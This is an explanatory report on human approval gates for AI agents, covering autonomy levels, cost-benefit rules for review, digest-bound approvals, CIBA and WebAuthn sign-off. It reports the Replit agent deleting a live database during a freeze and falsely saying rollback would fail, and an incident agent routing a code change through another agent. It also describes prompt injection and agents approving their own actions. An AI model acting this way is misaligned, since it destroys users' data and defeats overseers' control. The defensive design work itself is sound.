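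Level numbers from different scales are not interchangeable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which the AI is the consultant at level 2 and the collaborator at level 3. The user is the consultant at level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, which means nearly the opposite. An organization that asks a vendor for a "level 3 agent" should also name the scale.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles as part of a wider system for rating risk, and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. This is sensible as long as the organization also records what the agent can access. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs only a simple approval to do so pose similar risks. Moving an agent from level 5 to level 4 makes it safer only if the approver sometimes rejects its actions.

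### Promotion and demotion

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that cap an agent's level. A developer would give an outside body a test copy of the agent, along with evidence that it stays at or below a given level. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate for that combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. Adding a database tool, for example, would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, perhaps through a faster process if the change was minor.

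One proposed way to measure an agent's level is to find the least human help it needs to do its job. Testers first run the agent with no help and place it at level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. The method does not measure whether the agent is safe with so little help, since an agent that finishes every task alone may still follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in text it reads.

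While certificates cover only how an agent loses standing, the Cloud Security Alliance sets out a series of levels, named after job titles, through which an agent can earn more.

| Level | What the agent may do | Some conditions for reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | Starting level |
| Junior | Recommend actions and carry them out after approval | 2 weeks as Intern, vulnerability assessment |
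| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | 4 weeks as Junior, over 95% accuracy, penetration test |
| Principal | Act alone within its domain and refer unusual cases to people | 8 weeks as Senior, over 99% accuracy, adversarial testing, risk committee approval |

Each promotion also requires measurable business value, a record with no critical incidents, and the consent of the agent's technical and business owners. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal. The six agencies similarly recommend that organizations extend access and autonomy gradually and withdraw them after failures. Demotion only has an effect if the gateway's rules change with the job title, so that actions the agent took alone as a Senior now wait for a person's approval.

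The ladder requires weaker evidence than its percentages suggest. For a Junior agent, the framework equates accuracy with the share of recommendations people accept. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it would give the agent a score of 100%, and the agent would then be allowed to act without that reviewer. A fairer test would compare a sample of the recommendations with what happened afterwards.

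Eight weeks without a critical incident may be weak evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a critical incident. The agent has about a 45% chance (0.9999^8,000) of getting through the eight weeks without one, even though it would cause one every ten weeks on average.

An agent's good record can also go out of date when its underlying model changes. An Anthropic agent helps with security incidents by reading production logs, posting in Slack and drafting reports. In November 2025, according to Clinton, the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any human had arrived, the agent found the cause and asked another agent with access to the code to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production, so the episode ended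 well, and Anthropic now uses this kind of cooperation regularly.

Clinton concludes that organizations should limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on what they believe the model can't do. The episode also supports treating a new model as a new agent. Feng and colleagues' certificates would lapse when the model changed. A tier system that demotes agents only after incidents would have kept this agent in the same tier.

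### The maturity of an organization's controls

Anthropic's 2026 guide sorts an organization's controls, not its agents, into three tiers. Sources differ on the tiers' names. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Other accounts of the guide, including Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) and Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*, list Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Anthropic's public download doesn't resolve the difference because it is an eight-page excerpt without the tier tables. The guide itself probably uses Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, because Pomerium quotes a sentence from it predicting that Advanced controls will become the Enterprise standard.

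"Advanced" is the middle tier in one version and the top tier in the other, so an organization that claims to be Advanced should list its controls. The table below uses the readers' names for the tiers. It follows Pomerium's summary in *Anthropic’s “Zero Trust for AI Agents” Ebook*, with details from Black & White Path.

| Control | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A cryptographic identity for each agent, short-lived tokens | Managed certificates, mutual TLS | Keys in hardware, proof of which software is running |
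| Access | Permissions by role, everything else denied | Permissions by attribute, temporary extra rights | Continuous authorization, rights that expire with the task |
| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A separate sandbox for each agent | Hardware that shields the agent's data while in use |
| Records | Logs with request IDs | Unalterable logs, traces across several agents | Live feeds to security staff, full history of each action |
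| Monitoring and response | Alerts at fixed thresholds, automated first sorting | Learned patterns of normal behavior, automatic containment | Machine-learning analysis, automated response plans |
| Inputs and outputs | Format checks, simple filters | Filters for known attacks and for meaning | Classifiers that detect attacks, human approval |
| Integrity and governance | Version-controlled settings, written policies | Signed settings, a governance board | Systems replaced instead of edited, policies enforced by software |

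Each tier builds on the one before. Foundation is the minimum, and long-lived API keys don't meet it. Pomerium considers Foundation enough only for small teams. Sprinto's *Anthropic’s Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents* describes Enterprise as the target for most organizations of any size and Advanced as the tier for regulated, high-stakes settings.

The six agencies are stricter than Anthropic's guide in places. They recommend mutual TLS for all calls between agents and services, which the guide reserves for the Enterprise tier, and a fresh authorization decision for every request, which it reserves for Advanced. A company could meet the guide's entry standard and still fall well short of the agencies' advice. Diffuser complains that the guide names no authors and cites no sources, which makes it hard to judge why a control belongs in one tier rather than another.

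Pomerium's table lists human approval only under Advanced, as a check on what agents send out or do. But Pomerium also reports that the guide considers approval valuable at any tier and non-negotiable for consequential actions. Black & White Path doesn't list it under any tier and mentions it only as part of protecting access to tools. The most plausible reading is that consequential actions need a person's approval at every tier, so the table doesn't mean that a small company can leave this until later. A small company has particular reason to require approval, because it has fewer other controls to catch a mistake.

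However, the guide recommends installing software updates automatically, without human approval, wherever an outage from a bad update would be tolerable, because waiting for a person leaves known flaws open to attack. It says people should decide on containment during security incidents, but its Enterprise column lists containment as automatic. Automating only limited containment steps that people have approved in advance, as OpenAI suggests, could reconcile the two.

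### When asking is worth the cost

Tiers sort actions into groups, but an organization still has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. A simple calculation can help. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, d the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action, and c the cost of asking. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is pL. If a person reviews the action first, some harmful actions still get through, and the expected cost is p(1 − d)L + c. Asking is cheaper when

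p × d × L > c.

The formula uses all three of the agencies' criteria. Likelihood is p, impact is L, and reversibility lowers L because the organization can recover part of the loss. The formula also includes the reviewer's ability, which the agencies' list leaves out. The cost c covers the reviewer's time, the delay, and harmless actions the reviewer rejects.

Suppose p = 0.001 and d = 0.7. These numbers are illustrative, and real catch rates may be quite different. A possible loss of $500,000 then justifies spending up to 0.001 × 0.7 × $500,000 = $350 on a review, while a possible loss of $20 justifies about one cent. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and takes two minutes, each review costs $2 and is worth the money when the possible loss is above about $2,900.

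If one refund in a thousand is wrong, reviewing a $900 refund is worth only 63 cents by this measure, so the retailer's supervisor shouldn't be checking it. But false claims about missing parcels are probably far more common than that, so the retailer may still be right to require approval. The formula is also useful for exposing the assumptions behind a limit. Requiring approval for everything above $50, for example, makes financial sense only if the retailer expects at least one in 18 of the refunds just above that limit to be wrong.

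The formula is limited because it compares only two options, asking a reviewer and letting the action through. If reviewers rarely notice a certain kind of harm, d is close to zero and the result will be to let the action through, however large the loss. In that case the organization should consider blocking the action or checking it some other way.

### Unknown probabilities

Nobody knows p precisely. It can also change, because an attacker can choose when to strike and a new model can behave differently from the old one. Anthropic's incident agent read only internal material and still did something nobody had expected, although Clinton suggests that an agent that reads no untrusted content carries almost no agent-specific risk.

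If a review costs $2 and d = 0.7, the review is worthwhile when p is greater than 2 ÷ (0.7 × L).

| Possible loss | Asking pays if at least this share of actions is harmful |
|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 7 |
| $900 | 1 in 315 |
| $500,000 | 1 in 175,000 |

A rough estimate of p is enough when the possible loss is very small or very large. Few organizations would keep an agent that got one in seven routine actions wrong, so they don't need to review $20 decisions by the agents they do keep. For very large losses, an organization would need around 525,000 consecutive harmless payments to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 175,000 is harmful, even if the payments were independent. It will rarely have that much evidence, so it should require human approval. Better estimates of p matter most for losses in between, such as the retailer's $900 refunds.

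### Irreversible harm

Expected losses also understate harm that an organization can't recover from. Under the formula, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $500,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $500, but the larger loss would bankrupt a company with $400,000 in the bank. Such a company needs a separate rule that a person must approve any action that could cause a loss it can't survive, whatever p is.

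AWS goes further and requires approval for every irreversible action. Taken literally, this rule is too broad. The retailer's agent can't unsend an email, so a supervisor would have to approve every reply it sends to customers. It seems better to raise the estimate of L when an action is irreversible, and to require approval automatically only when the loss would be both permanent and serious.

Approval isn't enough to prevent the worst losses, because a reviewer with d = 0.7 misses three harmful actions in ten. If the organization fears that an agent will delete its production database, Clinton advises removing the delete function from the agent's tools. A person can still delete the database by other means in the rare case that it's necessary.

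### Harm from sequences of small actions

The formula can also fail when it treats each action separately, as with the fraudsters who claimed a $50 refund on each of 200 orders. Using the same illustrative numbers, reviewing one refund is worth 3.5 cents, so the agent would never ask for approval. But the refunds aren't independent, because the same people claimed them all. Reviewing them together as one $10,000 action is worth $7.

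The gateway can catch this by keeping a running total and applying the formula to it. The total has to cover all tickets and all agents, since fraudsters can easily open new tickets. If a review costs $2, the gateway would ask a supervisor to review the 58th refund, after $2,850 had gone out. This would delay honest customers' refunds that day, whereas a fixed daily cap would refuse them. The Cloud Security Alliance also asks for limits on both cumulative impact and single transactions.

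A running total doesn't help when steps are harmful only in combination. Resilient Cyber gives the example of an agent that can read a customer database and send email. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent send the customer list to a stranger. Sprinto adds that security software looking for malware wouldn't flag this, because every step uses trusted programs and valid credentials.

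OpenAI's concept of the "maximum completed effect" is more useful here. It means the most serious outcome an agent can cause before someone or something else must make an independent decision. For the agent with the database and the email account, that outcome is a leak of every customer's details. The organization can put an approval gate on the email step and estimate L from everything the agent has read so far, not just the email. An agent that has opened only public product pages could then send messages freely, while one that has read customer records would need approval. OpenAI warns that such a gate controls only the path it is on, so the agent must have no other way to send the data out.

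The gateway therefore has to track past actions across multiple agents. Anthropic's incident agent had no permission to change code, but it got a code change made by asking an agent that had permission. Human review before production limited the result, and it applied no matter how many agents had worked on the change.

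## How an approval request travels from agent to action

When an action needs approval, software has to hold it, send it to someone with the authority to decide, and make sure that only what that person approved runs. The point where this happens is called the approval gate. One company found in 2025 that asking the agent to wait is not enough.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an AI agent from Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. According to SaaStr,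 the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback.

The freeze was a soft boundary, because evidently no software between the agent and the database enforced it. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, so mistakes made while building an app could destroy live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now gives each app a development database, which the agent can edit, and a production database, which it can read but not modify. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies changes to the production database's structure only after the user approves them.

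*Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, a software developer's blog post (Holloran, 2026), recommends putting approval rules in ordinary code because persuasion cannot stop an "if" statement from running.

### Eight steps from proposal to payment

In a joint blog post promoting their companies' products, Kaul of IBM Consulting and the security-key maker Yubico describe an agent that wants to transfer $500,000 to "Vendor X". Suppose the vendor is a steel supplier called Harlow Steel, and a manufacturer's agent has proposed paying its invoice. A gate could handle the proposal like this:

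1. The gate intercepts the agent's call to the payment tool and holds it. The agent has no credentials for the payment service, so it can't go around the gate.
2. The gate writes out the payee, account number, amount and other parameters in a standard form.
3. It computes a digest of that text, which is a short fingerprint like the hashes that link log entries.
4. It picks an approver with authority over payments of this size, such as the company's financial controller, and shows them the transfer.
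5. It records the answer together with the digest, the time and an expiry time.
6. If the answer is yes, the gate checks that the policy still allows the transfer and that nothing relevant has changed.
7. It marks the approval as used and sends the payment once.
8. It stores the request, the answer and the result as evidence.

If the controller refuses or doesn't answer in time, the gate never sends the payment.

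### Tying the approval to one transfer

Steps 2 and 3 allow action binding, which ties an approval to the exact parameters of one action. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) sets out a detailed design for this, the EMILIA Protocol (EP). The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It comes from Schrock's own company, and the IETF has not adopted it. The August 2026 version expires on February 17, 2027.

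A standard form is necessary because software can write the same transfer in many ways. One program might list the amount before the payee, and another might add spaces, and each version would have a different digest. Schrock uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which puts the fields in a fixed order and removes optional spacing, followed by SHA-256, a function that turns text of any length into 256 bits. If A is the action and C(A) is its standard form, the digest is

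d = SHA-256(C(A)).

The controller's approval applies to d, the digest of the call submitted for approval. Just before paying, the gate computes a new digest, d′, from the call it is about to execute, and it continues only if d′ = d. If an attacker changes the account number after the controller has approved the transfer, the digests won't match and the gate won't make the payment.

| | Approved | About to run |
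|---|---|---|
| Action | Send payment | Send payment |
| Amount | $500,000.00 | $500,000.00 |
| Payee | Harlow Steel | Harlow Steel |
| Account ending | 4471 | 9026 |
| Digest | d | d′, which differs from d |

The approval is void for the altered transfer, even though the payee's name and the amount are the same. An attacker could try to prepare two transfers with the same digest, get the legitimate one approved and submit the other. With SHA-256, this would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

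It is easier to attack something the digest leaves out. If the call contains only the name "Harlow Steel" and the payment service looks up the account later, an attacker who edits the vendor record can redirect the money without changing the digest. Similarly, approval to run a script doesn't cover the script's contents unless the gate includes a digest of the file. Schrock's sample wire transfer contains a hash of the beneficiary's account number, which keeps the number private while binding the approval to it.

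Binding also does not prevent a transfer that was fraudulent from the start. If hidden text in an invoice led the agent to propose the account ending in 9026, the digest would tie the controller's approval to the wrong account, and only the controller or another check could catch the error.

### Who compares the digests

The comparison protects the money only if the payment can't go out until the comparison has been made. Schrock defines three levels of enforcement and requires each system to declare which one it uses. At the strongest level, the payment service itself verifies the approval before it pays, so nobody can bypass the check without controlling that service. At the middle level, a gate between the agent and the payment credentials checks the approval. Schrock considers this strong protection against agent errors and prompt injection, but someone who can change the gate's code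 can get around it. At the weakest level, actions run whether or not they were approved, and the approval records are only for audits.

A middle-level gate could probably have stopped the Replit deletion, which involved an agent's mistake, not a dishonest administrator. It would not stop a thief who stole the gate's own payment credentials, as the Nx attackers stole developers' tokens. For a $500,000 transfer, the stronger arrangement is worth the extra work if the bank or payment system supports it.

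### What the approver should see

The easiest approval screen to build shows the agent's own explanation, such as "I'm paying Harlow Steel's overdue invoice." Holloran advises never relying on that explanation, because the same model wrote it and proposed the action. If a stranger's hidden text has misled the model, its explanation may be just as convincing as an honest one. In the Replit case, the agent gave its user false information about recovery even though no attacker was involved.

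Holloran wants the screen to show the tool's name, its actual arguments, and the action's effect as computed by ordinary code. In the example, the code looks up the order and displays "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", which makes the error obvious. The agent might have summarized the action only as processing the customer's refund.

For the Harlow Steel transfer, software could compare the proposed account with the company's payment history. The screen might then read: "Pay $500,000.00 to Harlow Steel, account ending 9026. All 14 previous payments went to the account ending 4471." The sample request in Kaul's post, "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X," has no account number, so a controller who saw only that text could approve a payment to a thief.

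Some effects are hard to work out from a command's arguments alone. In these cases, a preview of what the command will do is more useful to the user than the command itself. For example, when a Replit user renames a database column, publishing the change can delete the column's data unless the user confirms that it is a rename. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the user test the app on a temporary copy of the production environment with the changes applied.

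AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences along with the proposed action. This seems to conflict with Holloran's advice, but reasoning can be useful as long as the reviewer doesn't mistake it for fact. In the July version of the draft, Schrock allows the agent a statement of up to 280 characters. The screen must show it as plain text without links, label it as the agent's unverified claim and keep it visibly separate from the action. The policy software must also ignore the statement when deciding how many approvals are necessary, so that the agent can't reduce that number through its wording.

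Schrock calls a false display the most serious risk in the protocol. An approver may sign the digest of one transfer while the screen shows another. The signing software must therefore build its display from the data it hashed, never from a separate description. For the most valuable actions, Schrock also requires a second display from an independent source, such as a message from the payment service to the approver's phone showing the amount and payee. Even then, cryptography can't prove what appeared on the screen or that the approver understood it.

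### In the agent's window or on another device

Many agent toolkits can show an approval request inside the application where the agent runs. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer marks a tool as needing approval with one line of code. When the model calls that tool, the run stops and returns the pending call with a saved state. The application shows the call to a user, records the answer and resumes the run from the saved state, even hours later.

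An approval prompt inside the application is convenient when the person using the agent is also the approver. The model can't skip the pause, because ordinary code imposes it. But an attacker can get past the prompt if the application isn't secure. In Ganesan's cases of coding agents, for example, files in a repository disabled the prompts. An agent that can control the user's browser or desktop might also click "approve" itself.

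Out-of-band approval uses a channel or device that the agent doesn't control, such as the controller's phone. An attacker who has taken over the agent's computer would then have to compromise the phone as well to forge an approval. The separate device doesn't help much if the agent writes the message the controller sees, because the description could be false, so the gate or the payment service should supply the details.

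AWS describes one way to connect a separate reviewer to a paused task. The workflow creates a token that identifies the waiting step, sends it to an approval application and pauses. The reviewer signs in to that application and approves or rejects the request. The application then returns the token with the decision, so the reviewer never handles the credentials that restart the workflow.

### CIBA, message by message

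*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard way for software to ask a person for approval on another device. The OpenID Foundation published the standard, usually shortened to CIBA, before LLM agents were common. It was designed for cases such as a call center verifying a caller or a shopper using a phone to authorize a payment at a till. In the Harlow Steel example, the gate corresponds to the till and the controller to the shopper.

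| Message | From | To | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate | Login server | Who should approve, what access the gate wants, an optional short code |
| 2 | Login server | Gate | A request ID and the number of seconds until it expires |
| 3 | Login server | Controller's phone | The request for approval |
| 4 | Controller's phone | Login server | Proof of the controller's identity, and a yes or no |
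| 5 | Gate | Login server | The request ID, to ask for the result |
| 6 | Login server | Gate | An access token, or an error |
| 7 | Gate | Payment service | The payment and the access token |

The standard covers the first six messages but leaves the exchange with the phone largely to the login server. In message 1, the gate must prove its identity and identify the approver with exactly one hint, such as an email address or a token from an earlier login. The request ID in message 2 contains at least 128 random bits so nobody can guess it. In one example, the ID expires after 120 seconds and the gate must wait at least two seconds between attempts to collect the result.

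Until the controller answers, message 6 is the error "authorization_pending". If the gate polls too often, the error is "slow_down", and the gate must wait at least five seconds longer between polls. Other errors include "access_denied", when the controller refuses, and "expired_token", when the request expires. Once the controller approves, the login server issues the access token and the request ID stops working.

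This is CIBA's "poll" mode. In "ping" mode, the login server notifies the gate that a result is ready, and the gate collects it. In "push" mode, the server sends the tokens directly to the gate. An organization chooses the mode when it registers the gate, and the choice doesn't change what the controller sees.

Two of CIBA's optional protections work less well for agents that run in the background. The first is the code in message 1, such as "W4SCT", which appears both on the phone and on the device where the transaction began so the user can check that the two match. A background agent may have no screen to show it on. The second is a secret "user code", which software must ask the user for each time it requests approval. This stops strangers from sending unsolicited requests, but it also stops a background agent from asking for approval when the user isn't there to type the code.

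### Carrying the details of the transfer

A basic CIBA request asks for a broad "scope", such as access to payments. If the controller agrees, the resulting token might allow any payment. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, published as RFC 9396, solve this with a field called "authorization_details", which software can add to a CIBA request. Adapted from their example, the details of the transfer could look like this:

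```
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {
    "currency": "USD",
    "amount": "500000.00"
  },
  "creditorName": "Harlow Steel",
  "creditorAccount": {
    "accountNumber": "20074471"
  }
}]
```

The login server must reject these details if it doesn't recognize their type or if any fields are missing or invalid. Otherwise, it uses them to ask the controller for consent. If the controller approves, the server makes the details available to the payment service, either inside the access token or in response to a query about the token. The payment service compares them with the payment it has been asked to make, and should refuse if the agent or an attacker has substituted the account ending in 9026.

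This comparison lets the payment service apply rules, such as allowing a payment for less than the approved amount, whereas a digest shows only whether two actions are identical. But Lodderstedt and colleagues specify no general method for comparing two sets of details, because the meaning of each field depends on the service. Each service therefore needs its own rules, and a mistake in them could let through a payment that the controller never approved.

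The details also don't make the token single-use. In the RFC's example, the token lasts an hour, long enough to send the same $500,000 many times unless the payment service tracks how often the token has been used. CIBA prevents the gate from redeeming a request ID twice but doesn't limit how often the gate can use the resulting token.

With CIBA, the gate decides when to ask for approval. In another draft under discussion at the IETF, the protected service makes this decision. When the agent's software attempts the transfer, the payment service can answer with a challenge. The software takes the challenge to a login server, which obtains any necessary approval and issues a token for that transaction. The payment service then accepts the token as evidence. An advantage is that the payment can't go through if the software skips the approval request.

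### When nobody answers

If the controller is on a plane, the request shouldn't stay open forever. AWS recommends setting a time limit, after which the system notifies a second reviewer, escalates to management or falls back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. A second reviewer should have the same authority and see the same information as the first. Otherwise an attacker could wait for the request to pass to someone less able to judge it.

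The right time limit depends on the action and the approver. CIBA's sample limit of two minutes suits a shopper holding a phone, but a controller who has to call the vendor may need longer. In Schrock's example, each approver has 15 minutes. A longer limit gives people more time to check the request, but circumstances are more likely to change before they respond.

Sometimes the approver answers but the gate can't complete its checks, perhaps because the server that lists revoked keys is down. Schrock distinguishes three results: "satisfied", "refuse" and "indeterminate". A missing check gives "indeterminate", which must never count as a pass. An attacker who disables the server can then delay payments but can't get a fraudulent one approved. Delays can also be costly, so an organization needs an emergency procedure that doesn't involve turning off the gate.

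A refusal should be final for that request. Holloran suggests giving the model a short reason, such as "amount exceeds order total", so it can correct the mistake or explain it to the user instead of repeating the call.

### Changes between approval and execution

An approval can go out of date while the action waits. The controller might approve the transfer at 2:00, and a colleague might pay the same invoice separately at 2:05. At 2:10 the parameters still match the digest, but the company no longer owes the money. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

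The gate can catch some changes that happen while a request is waiting by repeating its checks just before execution. Holloran would have it check again that the approver has permission to take the action personally, since their role may have changed in the meantime. If approvers didn't need that permission, a support agent who can't issue a $5,000 refund could get one through by approving an AI agent's request for it. Schrock includes a digest of the policy in what the approver signs. If the company has since changed its policy, the signed digest won't match the current policy's digest, and the gate must refuse the action.

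These checks cover permissions and policies, so they would miss a change to the invoice. One remedy is to include the invoice's status and version number in the action, so that any change to the record invalidates the approval. The same approach works for a database. If a person approves deleting 40 inactive accounts and the query would match 4,000 by the time it runs, the gate should block the deletion. Binding the approval to the list of accounts instead of the query would prevent the deletion of accounts the person hadn't approved.

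The gate should include only facts that could change the decision. If every minor edit to a vendor's record voided the approval, the controller would have to approve the same transfer repeatedly.

### Paying only once

Replay means using the same approval again. An attacker may do this deliberately, but Holloran lists accidental causes: a double-click, a retry after a timeout, or a program that crashes after making the payment but before recording it. The digest does not prevent replay because the second payment is identical to the first.

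Schrock's design gives each attempt at approval a unique random value, which the system that executes the action accepts only once. That system has to check that the value is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the system could both read "unused" at the same moment and both pay Harlow Steel, sending it $1 million in total.

If the gate crashes after marking the approval as used, it may have no record of whether the payment went out. Retrying could pay the invoice twice, while giving up could leave it unpaid. A common solution is to include a fixed ID in the payment request. If the gate repeats the request with the same ID, the payment service returns the original result instead of paying again. Holloran recommends using the tool call's ID.

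One-time use is guaranteed only among systems that share the same record, since two independent payment services could each accept the same approval. In the July version of the draft, Schrock said that an approval could be used at most once "globally", but the August version added the shared-record limit. It also requires the approval to name the intended service, which reduces the risk that another service will accept it.

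### Preventing self-approval

An agent must not be able to approve its own action. Schrock requires the approver to have a different identity from the agent that proposed the action, and the company's policy or login server to select the eligible approvers. An agent that could choose its approver might name an account it controls. For the same reason, the gate rather than the agent should fill in the approver's identity in a CIBA request.

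An approval isn't necessarily independent just because the requester and approver have different names. Suppose the controller lets an assistant agent read their email, and the gate sends approval links there. The agent could open a link and approve the transfer in the controller's name unless the page requires something the agent doesn't have. AWS accepts email as a way to reach reviewers, but an organization that sends approval requests by email should check which agents can read the mailbox.

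The same person can also instruct an agent and approve its request. An employee might tell an agent to pay a friend's company and then approve the payment. The proposer and approver still have different identities, because the agent proposed the payment. To catch this, the gate needs a record of who gave the agent its task and a rule that someone else must approve. This rule makes sense for company payments but not for personal purchases, where the person who gave the instruction is usually the right approver. When a company's policy requires several approvers, Schrock's design counts each person only once.

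### What the receipt proves

AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the action, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the notification and the response. An ordinary database can store these records, but its operator may be able to change them. Schrock's "trust receipt" is meant to convince an outsider who doesn't trust that operator. It contains the full action, the details each approver signed, the signatures, and a record that the system used the approval. It also includes proof that the receipt was in a log at a certain point, so an auditor can check it without a network connection.

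Approvers sign with keys they hold, usually in a phone or security key, so the operator of the approval system can't forge their signatures. But the auditor relies on a directory to know which key belongs to which person. An operator who can edit the directory could add its own key under the controller's name and sign whatever it liked. Schrock therefore wants the organization itself to sign the directory, or a second party to confirm each new key.

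Schrock writes that "a receipt is evidence, not authorization." The payment service or login server still allows or blocks the transfer. A valid receipt doesn't prove that the controller understood the transfer, that the transfer was legal, that the money arrived or that the controller's key is still valid.

The design is at an early stage. Schrock's mathematical models support properties such as one-time use and the ban on self-approval, but they don't cover every part of the protocol or show that a particular company has installed it correctly. In July 2026, a separately written program passed 164 tests from an older version of the project's test set. The newer format for checking approvals before execution has only one reference program, which Schrock's project tested with 27 of its own cases. The reference software doesn't yet record which of the three enforcement levels a system uses,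 so an auditor may have to find out separately whether the payment service checked the approval.

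## Sign-off with a hardware key

If the controller approves the Harlow Steel transfer by clicking a button, the payment service has to trust whatever software reports the click. A hardware key replaces that report with a signature the service can verify. The key may be a small device that plugs into a computer, such as Yubico's YubiKey, or a chip inside a phone or laptop. Either way, it holds private keys that even its owner can't copy out.

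Most hardware keys support WebAuthn, a standard for logging in to websites without a password. The World Wide Web Consortium adopted the latest version, *Web Authentication* (2026), on August 25. Approval systems mostly reuse the login procedure, so its details determine what an approval can prove.

### How WebAuthn works

The controller first registers the device with the payment service. The device creates a key pair for that service alone, keeps the private key and hands over the public key, which the service stores with the controller's account. Each later login takes five steps:

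1. The service sends the controller's browser a challenge, a long random number it has never used before.
2. The browser puts the challenge into a short text called the client data and adds the origin, which is the address of the site making the request.
3. The browser sends the device a hash of the client data and the site's domain name. If the device has no key for that domain, it stops.
4. The controller touches the device and, if the service requires it, enters a PIN or scans a fingerprint.
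5. The device signs, and the browser returns the signature to the service.

The device signs

authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The device fills in the authenticator data itself. It consists of at least 37 bytes: 32 for a hash of the domain name, one for flags that record events such as a touch, and four for a counter that normally goes up with each signature.

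The service checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the origin is its own address. An attacker who recorded an earlier signature can't reuse it, because each request has a new challenge. A controller might type a password into a convincing copy of the payment site, but the copy can't get a valid signature, because the browser reports the copy's real address and the device has no key for it.

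This protection requires an honest browser. Malware that has taken over the computer can pose as the browser and supply any origin it likes.

### A touch, a PIN and a person

WebAuthn distinguishes user presence from user verification. Presence means that somebody touched the device, which anyone nearby could do. Verification means that the person also passed a check, such as a PIN or fingerprint. The device does this check itself, so the service never receives the PIN. The device records presence and verification in separate flags.

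A service can require verification, prefer it or discourage it. "Preferred" is the default, and under that setting a login succeeds even if nobody entered a PIN. An approval system that kept the default could let anyone who found the controller's key on a desk approve a transfer. The system should require verification and check the verification flag before paying.

W3C adds that a service shouldn't count verification as an extra factor the first time a key reports it. Otherwise, a thief could set a PIN on a stolen key that had none and appear to be the verified owner. A company can avoid this by having employees set their PINs when they receive their keys.

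Even verification shows only that the user is the same one as before, not who that user is. In WebAuthn, several people who share a device count as one user. If the controller's assistant knows the PIN, the assistant's approvals look exactly like the controller's.

### Evidence about the device

The signature on a challenge is called an assertion. Attestation is separate evidence of what kind of device holds the key, usually given once at registration. The manufacturer installs an attestation key in the device, and the device uses that key to sign each new public key it creates. The service can use a certificate from the manufacturer to confirm that the signature came from a particular model.

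Attestation is important for approving agents' actions because WebAuthn also allows keys held in ordinary software or on a server, where a program can set the presence and verification flags with no person present. If an agent could register such a program under the controller's name, it could approve its own transfers with mathematically valid assertions. A company that wants proof of a physical touch therefore has to reject keys without attestation, as well as keys with "self attestation", in which the new key signs its own attestation.

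Ordinary attestation identifies the model of a hardware key but not the individual device, because manufacturers often give the same attestation key to a whole batch to protect users' privacy. Companies can use a variant called enterprise attestation to identify one device and match it to the employee who received it. According to Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics*, its newest keys can do this for 16 services, up from two.

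Many passkeys are copied between a person's devices through a cloud account. That's convenient if a phone breaks, but it means a signature doesn't tie the approval to one piece of hardware. The authenticator data includes a permanent flag that marks keys that can be copied, so an approval system can refuse them.

### From a login key to an approval key

A login challenge is random and has no connection to any action. To turn the login into an approval, the service derives the challenge from the action. If d is the digest of the Harlow Steel transfer and n is a random number that the service uses once, the challenge can be

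c = SHA-256(d ‖ n).

The controller goes through the same five steps, and the device signs data that includes c. Before paying, the service recomputes the challenge from n and the transfer it is about to make, and it does not pay if the result differs from c.

The number n prevents replay, which d alone can't do because two identical payments have the same digest.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a related standard for payments, calls storing payment details in the challenge a "misuse" of the field, which exists to prevent replay. This objection is weak when the challenge includes a fresh n, because the field still prevents replay. W3C's other two objections are stronger. Without a common format, each bank would have to invent its own, and plain WebAuthn doesn't require the browser to show the person the payment details.

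If every check passes, the payment service can draw four conclusions, and each of them rests on an assumption.

| Conclusion | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The controller's key signed this transfer and no other | The company registered the key to the right person, and the digest covers every important detail |
| The key signed after the service sent the challenge | The service chose n at random and accepts it only once |
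| Someone touched the device and passed its PIN or fingerprint check | Attestation showed a model that enforces both |
| The request came through the service's own website | No malware had taken over the browser |

The service can't conclude that the controller saw the account number. It knows only that the number is part of what the key signed.

### The Agent Authenticator

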